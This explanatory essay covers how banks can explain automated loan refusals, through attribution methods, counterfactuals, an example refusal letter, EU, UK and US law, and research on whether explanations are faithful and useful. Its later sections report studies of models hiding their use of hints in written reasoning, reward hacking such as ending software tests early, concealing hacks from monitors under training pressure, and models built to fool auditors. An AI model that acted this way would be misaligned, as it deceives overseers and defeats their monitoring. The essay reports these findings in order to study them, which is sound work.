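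The result also depends on whom the bank compares her with. Suppose that people who only just qualify typically earn €28,000, have missed one payment and have a debt ratio of 0.3, which gives them a score of 0.22. Relative to them, her missed payments contribute −0.5, her debt ratio −0.2 and her income +0.08. Her income now counts for her instead of against her, though neither she nor the model has changed. Both attributions are correct, so the bank has to tell her which comparison it used.

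### Shapley values

Many models have no simple weights to read off. For these models, software often uses *Shapley values*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among players who had contributed unequally. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee turned them into SHAP, now a widely used method for explaining models. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the difference in score as the winnings.

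The calculation has four steps:

1. Start from the average applicant's record and note its score.
2. Replace the average values with the applicant's own, one at a time, and note how much the score changes each time.
3. Repeat this for every possible order of the inputs.
4. Average the changes for each input.

Three inputs have six possible orders. Missed payments lower the score by 0.75 whether they come first or last. If they come first, the score falls from 0.75 to 0, then to −0.2 and finally to −0.4. If they come last, it falls from 0.75 to 0.55, then to 0.35 and finally to −0.4.

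In symbols, the Shapley value of input *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. The score *v(S)* is the model's output when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and all the others have average values. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*, and the second is the change in the score when *i* is added to *S*.

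In a linear model such as the bank's, the effect of income doesn't depend on the other inputs, so the second bracket is always wᵢ × (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ), the weight times the difference from the average. The shares in the first bracket add up to 1, so the formula reduces to φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ), which is the calculation in the table.

The method is attractive because Shapley proved that it is the only one that meets four reasonable conditions. The amounts add up to the total, an input that never affects the score gets nothing, and two inputs with identical effects get equal amounts. Finally, if one score is the sum of two others, each input's amount for that score is the sum of its amounts for the other two.

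These conditions leave open how to explain an effect that two inputs produce only in combination. Suppose the model subtracts a further 0.6 from anyone who has at least two missed payments *and* a debt ratio of at least 0.4. The applicant now scores −1.0. Whichever of the two inputs is added later triggers the penalty, and each is added later in half of the orders, so the method splits the 0.6 equally. Missed payments get −1.05, the debt ratio gets −0.5, and income stays at −0.2. The equal split follows from treating every order alike, but the penalty belongs to the combination, which a list with one amount per input can't show. A letter would explain the decision better if it said that the two facts together counted heavily.

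Three inputs can be combined in 8 ways, but 30 can be combined in more than a billion, so for larger models software usually has to estimate the values from a sample unless the type of model allows a shortcut. In a linear model, the average applicant's score is the same as the average of all applicants' scores. In a complex model the two can differ, so the bank has to choose one as the starting point, and that choice is debatable.

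Inputs also tend to be correlated, so mixing one person's values with another's can produce an applicant aged 19 with thirty years of credit history. The bank learns very little from the model's score for someone who can't exist. Software can stick to realistic combinations, but it may then attribute part of the score to an input that the model never uses, because that input tends to accompany one that the model does use. Two competent analysts can therefore calculate different Shapley values for the same refusal, and an explanation can look convincing without naming the factors that produced the score.

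A lender that expects to explain thousands of refusals has good reason to prefer a simple model if it predicts repayment about as well.

### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to be different for the output to change. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed giving such explanations to people affected by automated decisions, partly because organisations could do this without revealing how the model works inside.

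The applicant fell 0.4 short. Dividing that by each weight gives the change that would have been enough if everything else had stayed the same:

- **Missed payments:** 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Payments come in whole numbers, so she needed one fewer, which would have given her a score of 0.1.
- **Income:** 0.4 ÷ 0.04 = 10, so she needed €40,000.
- **Debt ratio:** 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.2, so she needed a ratio of 0.2.

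Combinations work too. With an income of €35,000 and a debt ratio of 0.3, she would have scored exactly 0 despite both missed payments.

For a complex model, software has to search for the smallest change to her record that gets her over the threshold, running the model again for each change it tries. In the version with the extra penalty, one fewer missed payment would still be enough, because it also removes the penalty. But to qualify through a higher income alone, she would need €55,000 instead of €40,000. Her attribution for income is −0.2 in both versions, so it doesn't show that qualifying through a pay rise has become much harder.

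Even the figure of €40,000 is misleading, because it assumes that her debt ratio would stay at 0.4. She repays €12,000 a year. If she earned more and repaid the same amount, her debt ratio would fall, and both changes would raise her score. At an income of €36,500, her ratio would be about 0.33 and she would qualify. The bank's formula does give 0 for an income of €40,000 and a ratio of 0.4, but she would need €3,500 less income than the bank had told her. Counterfactuals need to account for such links between inputs.

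### Choosing among several true explanations

The bank now has a different attribution for each possible comparison, and many counterfactuals. A common rule is to report the counterfactual with the smallest change, but there is no natural way to compare one missed payment with €10,000 of income. Software often divides each change by the amount that feature typically varies among applicants. Suppose that incomes typically vary by €15,000, missed payments by 1 and debt ratios by 0.1. The change in debt ratio then counts as 2, the missed payment as 1 and the rise in income to €40,000 as 0.67. The rise in income is the smallest change, so the bank would advise her to earn a third more.

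The bank's explanation is better if it starts from what the applicant wants to do. If she plans to apply again, she needs to know what she can change. She can't undo her missed payments, but the model counts only those from the past two years, so if the older one is nearly two years old, she just has to wait for it to stop counting. If she wants to contest the refusal, the bank shouldn't leave a factor out of the explanation because she can't change it.

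The bank could also choose which reasons to give based on its own interests, even if every reason is true. It could cite income in every letter because customers rarely argue about their own salaries, or cite the debt ratio because it sells loans for paying off other loans. To guard against this, the bank should fix its rule for selecting reasons before it sees any applications, use it for everyone and write it down, so that an auditor can check the letters against it.

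When a model has only three inputs, the bank can list them all in order of their attributions, with a counterfactual for each one that people can change. A model with fifty inputs needs a cut-off, so the bank might list only the factors that together make up most of the difference from the average, and offer the rest on request.

### The letter

Under that rule, the applicant might receive this:

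> Dear Ms Novak,
>
> We have refused your application of 1 December 2026 for a loan of €8,000. A computer program made this decision by scoring your application. No member of staff reviewed it.
>
> The main reason is that you missed two payments in the past two years (the average for our applicants is 0.5). You also spend 40% of your income on debt repayments (the average is 30%), and you earn €30,000 a year (the average is €35,000). The score used no other information about you.
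>
> Any one of these differences would have been enough for us to approve the loan:
>
> - one missed payment instead of two;
> - debt repayments of €500 a month instead of €1,000;
> - an income of €36,500, with the same repayments.
>
> The missed payment of 3 February 2025 will stop counting on 4 February 2027. If you apply again between that date and 30 June 2027 and nothing else has changed, we will approve the same loan, even if we have changed our scoring system.
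>
> Please check our information. We took your income from your application, and your debt repayments and missed payments from your credit report. The missed payments were on 3 February 2025 (car loan) and 10 June 2026 (credit card). If anything is wrong, tell us and we will score your application again.
>
> You can also ask a person to reconsider the decision by writing to Anna Weber in our credit review team by 15 January. She can approve the loan whatever your score, and she will reply within 14 days. Please tell her about anything the score leaves out, such as an illness or a bank error behind a missed payment.
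>
> You may complain to the data protection authority at any time.

The letter leaves out the formula, the weights and the score of −0.4, none of which would help her do anything on her list. It gives the dates of the two missed payments because she couldn't tell from the count alone whether one of the debts was somebody else's.

The promise to honour the result until June binds the bank even if it changes its model. Without that promise, the bank could retrain the model in January, and she could wait until February only to fail under a new rule. A bank that won't make such a promise should at least warn her that its criteria may change.

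### What EU data protection law gives her

The law where she lives determines how much of the information in this letter she could demand, often based on whether a person took part in the decision.

| Law | Refusals it covers | What she gets | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Those made solely by automated means | An explanation, on request | Applies since 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Those that rest on a high-risk system's output, even if a person decides | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, on request | No practical effect before 2 December 2027 |
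| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Those made without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, and ways to challenge it | Apply since 5 February 2026 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Any refusal of credit | The main specific reasons | Long established |

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. For years lawyers disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or reasons for the individual result. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the main point on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22.

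A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit. An Austrian court held that this didn't explain how the agency had arrived at her rating, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK went to court again.

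The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to tell CK. The expert listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her on each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule over about a year, so that CK could check the answer.

The CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated process works and its result. The explanation has to cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Merely handing over a complex formula doesn't meet this requirement, and neither does describing every step of the process in detail. The organisation can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

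The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation. The judges didn't make such a statement compulsory or say that it would always be enough. People must also be able to understand which of their data the organisation used, so a letter that said only "one missed payment fewer would have been enough" would probably be insufficient. Ms Novak's letter is more likely to be sufficient because it lists all three inputs.

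Another part of Article 15 gives people the right to see the personal data an organisation holds on them, so they can check it. CK could also demand her actual credit profile and an explanation of why it differed from the favourable score she had received.

In CK's case the credit agency owed the explanation, although the phone company had turned her down. This fits the CJEU's earlier ruling in *SCHUFA* (December 2023) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A bank therefore can't necessarily avoid these rules by having an employee approve whatever decision the score leads to.

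### Trade secrets against the right to reasons

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it did not have to tell CK anything more because doing so would reveal a trade secret. Austrian law supported this position, because it generally denied people access to their data if that would reveal a business secret.

The CJEU rejected the Austrian rule because a country can't decide in advance that secrecy always outweighs a person's right to an explanation. An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. It may order partial disclosure, but the person should still be told something.

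This is a sensible division of labour, but it leaves CK dependent on others to check whether the explanation she is given is true. The expert's list of comparison scores would have let her test it herself. Under the judgment, such a list goes first to the authority or court if the agency objects, and she may never see it.

The conflict is also smaller than companies suggest, because the formula they most want to protect wouldn't count as an explanation anyway, but some conflict remains. Ms Novak's letter reveals two points at which someone with two missed payments only just qualifies: an income of €30,000 with a debt ratio of 0.2, and €36,500 with a ratio of about 0.33. A similar letter to someone with one missed payment would reveal a third point. In a linear model with three inputs, three such points are enough to work out almost exactly who gets a loan, so a rival would need only two letters.

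A linear model with fifty inputs would take at least fifty points to reconstruct, and a more complex model far more. The bank can also round its figures, as long as the advice remains true. So there is a real argument for keeping a very simple model secret, but a three-line credit formula is also the kind of secret least likely to be valuable.

### Whether Article 86 of the AI Act applies yet

The AI Act adds a separate right, set out in *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act website. The affected person can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision produces legal effects or affects her to a similar degree, in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

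The GDPR right applies only when a machine decided alone, but Article 86 can also apply when a person made the decision with AI's help. If a loan officer considered the score, read the file and then refused the loan on her own judgement, the GDPR right might not apply, but Article 86 could. Article 86 doesn't apply where another EU law already provides the same right, so it will mainly be used for these AI-assisted decisions.

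Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the European Union's July amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. But those sections include Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. The European Commission explained in *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation on the proposed amendment, that no system counts as high-risk while Article 6 doesn't apply, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. The final amendment kept this structure, so the applicant can't use the right until 2 December 2027.

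Even then, some people won't have a right to an explanation under Article 86. The exemption for systems already on the market covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so on its wording a private bank with an old, unchanged model wouldn't have to explain its decisions under that article. The list of high-risk uses also leaves out systems for detecting financial fraud, as the trade association Leaseurope notes in *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*. If the bank rejected an applicant because software flagged her as a possible fraudster, she would have to rely on the GDPR.

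### The UK's new rules

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten the part on automated decisions. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't cover earlier decisions.

The UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* contains Articles 22A to 22D, which cover automated decisions. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Article 22B restricts these decisions when they use especially sensitive data, such as health records. For significant decisions, Article 22C requires the organisation to give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers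 add to these safeguards through regulations that Parliament must approve.

Article 22C requires "information about decisions" but doesn't mention reasons or an explanation. The phrase could mean the letter above, or just a notice that a computer had refused the loan. The second reading would make the other safeguards nearly useless, since she can hardly contest a decision without knowing what it was based on. But the text doesn't rule it out, so guidance matters more in the UK than it would under a clearer law.

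The ICO published its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March, and the consultation closed on 29 May. The draft chapter *What rights do people have?* says organisations have to provide the Article 22C information proactively, and it treats the right of access separately. Someone who asks for her data should also receive meaningful information about the logic involved, and information on automated decisions the organisation has already made about her. So a UK applicant who finds her refusal notice too vague should make an access request. CJEU rulings from after 2020 don't bind UK courts, but judges may take *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* into account.

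Another draft chapter, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (ADM stands for automated decision-making), says that if an organisation provides the right information at the start, people's objections are more likely to be relevant, which makes the other safeguards easier to run. Organisations should also give people the chance to supply information that was left out of the decision, which is the purpose of the invitation to write to Anna Weber.

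The ICO asks for less in its material on recruitment. *Transparency and safeguards* advises that the information for candidates needn't be complex or help them "game the system". It should explain how the employer uses the tool to make decisions, how accurate the tool is and what safeguards exist. An employer could put all of this in a standard notice without telling a rejected candidate anything about her own result.

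The draft also helps organisations decide which systems the rules cover. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, in *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the rules cover systems that evaluate information about someone to reach a judgement, such as a credit score, but not those that only apply a rule set by a person, such as accepting only certain payment cards. Whether a decision is significant can depend on the person. Another law firm summary, *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* from Inside Privacy, gives the example of freezing a bank account, which affects some customers much more than others. Unless an organisation can confidently tell these customers apart, the ICO encourages it to apply the safeguards to everyone.

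A code of practice should eventually carry more weight than this guidance, because courts will have to take the final code into account where it is relevant and the ICO will have to consider it when enforcing the law. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the ICO to write the code, which will cover AI and automated decisions. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *Automated decision-making* (2026), expected it before the end of the year. In August the guidance was still a draft and the code was unfinished, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

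### The reasons US lenders must give

The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but its rules for credit are older and in some ways stronger than Europe's. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has to notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days. These duties apply whether a person or a machine made the decision, with no exception for complex models.

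Under Regulation B, a lender also can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. According to the official commentary, the reasons must be the ones the lender actually used, and listing more than four probably won't help the applicant. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes.

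A notice can meet these requirements and still be much less useful than Ms Novak's letter. The standard form in Regulation B lists reasons such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "Excessive obligations in relation to income". The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, or what would have been enough.

The commentary allows several methods for picking the reasons from a credit score. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just qualified. These are the two comparisons from the example. Low income is one of the reasons for her refusal under the first, but her income counted in her favour under the second, so the lender would leave it off the list.

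## Testing whether an explanation is faithful and whether it helps

Ms Novak can't tell from reading her letter whether it is true, because a bank whose model had really marked her down for her postcode could send her an identical letter.

A *faithful explanation* names the factors that produced the output. Whether an explanation helps is a separate question, which depends on whether readers make better decisions with it than without it. Readers may be unable to understand a faithful explanation, and they can still benefit from a false one. Suppose a rejection letter cited a loan applicant's missed payments when the model had actually used her overdraft charges. If she started paying on time, the charges might well stop too, and she would get her loan next year even though the letter had given the wrong reason.

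### Changing the factor that the explanation names

The basic check on faithfulness is the *perturbation test*. The tester changes the factor named in the explanation, runs the model again and sees whether the output moves. The letter gives missed payments as the reason, so the tester removes one, and the score rises from −0.4 to 0.1, as it should. The tester then changes things the letter doesn't mention, such as the postcode. If the score moves, the letter has left out a factor that affects it.

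Jay DeYoung and colleagues, in *ERASER* (2020), developed two measures of this kind for models that classify text. Adapted to the bank's score, with "removing" a factor taken to mean giving it the average applicant's value, they are:

comprehensiveness = distance between the real score and the score without the named factors

sufficiency = distance between the real score and the score with only the named factors

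Confusingly, a good explanation has a high figure for the first and a low one for the second. Ms Novak's score was −0.4 and the average applicant's is 0.75, so three possible letters would do as follows:

| Factors named in the letter | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Income only | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Missed payments only | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| All three inputs | 1.15 | 0 |

A letter that mentioned only her income would be true in a sense, because her income lowered her score relative to the average, but the test shows that her income explains little of the refusal.

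The test is less reliable for complex models, where the output may change only because the altered record is unrealistic. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Sara Hooker and colleagues addressed this by deleting the supposedly important parts of images and retraining the model on what was left. Many popular attribution methods were no better than random selection at finding the important parts. But retraining produces a different model. If the bank retrained its model without income, the new model might predict just as well by using the debt ratio, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the original had ignored income.

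*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes a check that takes less work. Julius Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the weights of trained image classifiers and found that the heat maps from some explanation methods hardly changed, so those maps can't have depended much on what the model had learned. The bank could scramble the weights in a copy of its own model. If the software still produced letters giving missed payments as the reason, it would be describing applicants in general and not the bank's model.

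### When attribution methods disagree

Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) and found that they often gave different answers for the same output. One of their measures is the overlap between two lists of top factors:

feature agreement = number of factors on both lists ÷ length of each list

Suppose one method ranks missed payments, income and debt ratio as an applicant's three most important factors, while another ranks missed payments, length of credit history and number of credit cards. They share one factor out of three, so their agreement is 0.33. The measure ignores order and direction, so two methods could score a perfect 1 even if income counted in the applicant's favour under one and against her under the other. Krishna and colleagues have stricter versions that take order and direction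 into account.

The two methods may disagree because they compared the applicant with different people, so disagreement doesn't prove that either is wrong. If they made the same comparison, a perturbation test can help choose between them. Most of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed had no such procedure and used ad hoc rules instead, which would let a bank pick the list that suits it.

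### Models built to give innocent explanations

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody designed the model to fool explanation methods. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) how to build a model that discriminates but appears not to when examined with two of the best-known explanation methods.

Many of the altered records that both methods send to the model look slightly unnatural, and another model can be trained to detect them. The researchers used such a detector to build a system that applied a biased rule to real people's records and an innocent rule to records that looked artificial. In an experiment on German credit data, the biased rule used gender and the innocent one used loan payments as a share of income. The explanations mostly reflected the innocent rule, though SHAP was harder to fool than LIME.

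A perturbation test is vulnerable to the same trick because it also relies on altered records. A suspicious auditor should compare decisions about real male and female applicants with similar finances, or ask for the code, where the detector would be easy to spot. The experiment shows that the trick is possible but not that lenders use it. Because the trick is possible, an explanation produced with the bank's own software, on a model only the bank can inspect, is weak evidence against an accusation of discrimination.

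### The written reasoning of language models

A *reasoning model* is a language model that writes out its working, known as its *chain of thought*, before giving an answer. If the bank used one to assess loan files, every decision would come with a page of sensible reasons that looked like an explanation. But the model would have generated that page too, and nothing guarantees that the decision depended on it.

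To find out, researchers plant a hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a typical procedure:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added that points to a particular option.
3. Count the hint as an influence only if the answer changed and now matches the hint.
4. For those cases, check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Suppose a tester asks 1,000 questions with four options each, and the model switches to the hinted answer in 200 cases. Its reasoning mentions the hint in 45 of them, so the raw rate is 45 ÷ 200, or 22.5%. But some switches would have happened without the hint, because models don't always answer a question the same way twice. If the model also switched to one of the two remaining options in 40 cases, about 20 for each option, then perhaps 20 of the 200 switches to the hinted answer were also due to chance.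 The corrected rate is 45 ÷ 180, or 25%.

The best-known experiment, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), measured how often models that used a hint to answer a question mentioned the hint in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Anthropic also trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to choose that answer more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings their reasoning mentioned the hint in under 2% of cases.

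Those models are now old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones. *Lie to Me* used the procedure on 12 models, with 498 questions and six types of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 of roughly 36,000 attempts (29%), which is often enough to matter. Two separate systems judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Using two was sensible because the result depends heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. For example, a model might write that the hint suggests C, say it will ignore the hint, and then choose C.

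The 2025 figures can be read more favourably. A model can copy an answer from a hint without reasoning, so it may have little to write down. METR found in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that when the clue was complicated enough to require reasoning, the chain of thought nearly always revealed its use. That is reassuring about elaborate schemes but much less so about loans, because a foreign surname can change a decision without any reasoning. Whatever reasons the model gave, the bank would have to run the perturbation test, submitting the same file under different surnames and comparing the decisions.

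Written reasoning is still worth reading. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes a 2025 OpenAI experiment in which a monitor looked for cases where a model ended software tests early so that they appeared to pass. The monitor caught 60% of cases from the model's actions alone and 95% when it could also read the reasoning.

### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

In work from 2025, OpenAI tried to train away bad reasoning by penalising a model for thinking about tricks. The model used fewer tricks but did not stop, and it no longer mentioned them in its reasoning.

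Google later encountered this by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for *reward hacking*, meaning shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly, also reached the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61% over the run, while features of the solutions that usually go with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

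The 61% is the fall in hacking vocabulary, and the 36.4% is the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention. The share it did mention fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, a relative drop of less than a third and about half the fall in vocabulary. A monitor that only searched for suspicious words would probably have lost more of its ability to detect hacks than one that assessed the meaning of the reasoning.

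The run was small and not part of any production model, and one accident is weak evidence for a general rule. But a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) describes a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer exposed to the penalty, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Together with OpenAI's result, this is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

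The same applies to lending. If the software company trained a model never to mention an applicant's ethnicity in its reasoning, the reasoning would look better, but the decisions might not change.

### Translating a model's internal activity into text

Written reasoning may also become less informative even without any penalty. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. So researchers are trying to read models' *activations*, the long lists of numbers a model computes between input and output.

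One method, from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, uses two language models. The first turns a list of activations into a short text. The second sees only the text and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, on the theory that a text from which one can recover the numbers must contain much of the information in them. The researchers measure success as:

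fraction of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average)

The trained pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect. These scores are respectable, but the formula does not measure whether the text is true.

The researchers therefore ran a version of the perturbation test. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the translated activations suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme it with "rabbit". They edited the translation to be about a mouse, turned it back into numbers and used the difference to alter the model's activations. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were very strange.

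The translations also include invented details. Given a passage about a royal dynasty, a translation might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such details are often false while the general theme is right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring words. They therefore give more weight to themes and recurring claims, and look for confirmation elsewhere. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the translations suggested that the model was fixated on the user's native language, and the team then found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

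By December 2026, Anthropic was running monitors based on tools of this type on its deployed models. Lindsey considers translation into text a tractable problem, but thinks the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That seems right for lending too. An auditor could use a translation to decide what to test next, but a lender should not paste one into a refusal letter.

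### Whether explanations improve decisions

People's opinion of an explanation is a bad measure of its usefulness. In a small 2019 study, Malin Eiband and colleagues gave people "placebic" explanations, which were worded like reasons but had no content, and people trusted the system about as much as when they got real ones. In a proper test, researchers give people decisions to make with advice from an AI system, show explanations to a randomly chosen half of the people, and make sure the advice is sometimes wrong.

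The test also has to separate cases where the AI's advice is right from cases where it is wrong. In an invented example, loan officers assess 100 applications where the right answer is known, and the AI's advice is right on 80.

| | Followed good advice (of 80) | Followed bad advice (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| With explanations | 72 | 15 | 77 |

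The explanations raised the officers' accuracy by seven points, and a vendor could truthfully advertise this. But the officers caught only five of the AI's 20 mistakes, compared with ten without explanations. Their accuracy rose because they agreed with the AI more often, and it would have been higher still, with 80 correct decisions, if they had accepted every suggestion. If the bank employs them to catch mistakes, the explanations made them worse at their job.

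Experiments often find this pattern. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct.

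Newer interfaces haven't stopped people from relying too much on AI. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), Gaole He and colleagues report a loan approval experiment with 306 people that compared a dashboard of explanations with a chat interface where people could ask questions about the model. Chat users understood the system better and trusted it more. Both groups relied on the AI too much, especially when a language model powered the chat. The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people who have seen an explanation overestimate how much they understand.

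In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues studied how much 308 people relied on language models' answers to factual questions. Supporting explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanations contradicted themselves. Polishing an explanation can therefore make a wrong answer harder to spot, because it leaves fewer contradictions for users to notice.

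Doctors are susceptible too. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases and chest X-rays. Unaided, they were right 73.0% of the time. Half of those who then got an AI's predictions also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced each prediction. Some predictions came from a model that was deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

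| | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps for the biased model could highlight areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have revealed the bias. They recovered only an estimated 2.3 of the lost points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have had no benefit. The explanations could be reasonably faithful and still fail to protect their readers.

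Some studies have found that explanations help. Julian Senoner and colleagues (2024) gave factory workers an AI that looked for product defects and radiologists one that looked for lung lesions. In both jobs, people who saw heat maps outperformed people who saw only the AI's verdict, and they were better at overruling its mistakes. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route easy to check, but people didn't bother to check when it took as much effort as solving the maze.

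Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations help to the extent that they let people verify the AI's advice, and that most explanations don't allow this. This accounts for much of the conflicting evidence. An inspector can look where the heat map points and see whether there is a scratch. Someone judging a review has already read it, so highlighted words add little. The clinicians are harder to explain this way. They could also see where the heat maps pointed, but recognising that an area is irrelevant takes time and some suspicion of the AI.

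The argument suggests that showing attributions beside the score will help the bank's loan officer find errors in the data, but not in the model. If the screen shows that two missed payments drove the score, she can open the file and check whether the debts are really Ms Novak's. She can't check whether a missed payment deserves a weight of −0.5, because the file contains no evidence about that. The people with the test records still have to look for errors in the model.

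These experiments study people who receive advice and then make a decision. Ms Novak's letter serves a different purpose because it explains a decision already made about her, so the results don't apply directly to her case. The bank could run its own trial by giving several hundred volunteers an invented financial history and a refusal based on it, with an error planted in half of the records. Some volunteers would get the full letter and the others a bare list of reasons. The bank could then measure how many people found the error, how many complained about an error-free record, and how many could say what to change before applying again.

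### The case for models that people can read directly

The bank could avoid the difficulty of testing explanations by using a model that people can read directly. Cynthia Rudin argues for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She reasons that a separate explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. With a readable model, the calculation itself is the explanation, as it was for Ms Novak's three inputs.

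Rudin argues that simple models do not generally predict less well than complex ones when the data are tables of meaningful facts, although this is the usual objection to them. One of her examples is a model that uses a few rules about age, sex and earlier offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use. In 2018 her team also entered a competition, organised by the credit-scoring company FICO, to explain a complex lending model. They built a readable model instead, and it performed about as well as the complex models they had tried.

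Two successes don't show that a readable model is good enough for every lender, and a bank with millions of loans may find that a small gain in accuracy is worth a lot of money. But the bank can measure that gain, and at least for credit, it should have to justify using the more complex model. If a readable model refuses 8.2% of good applicants and a complex one 8.0%, the bank should have to explain why the difference justifies giving applicants reasons that nobody can fully check.

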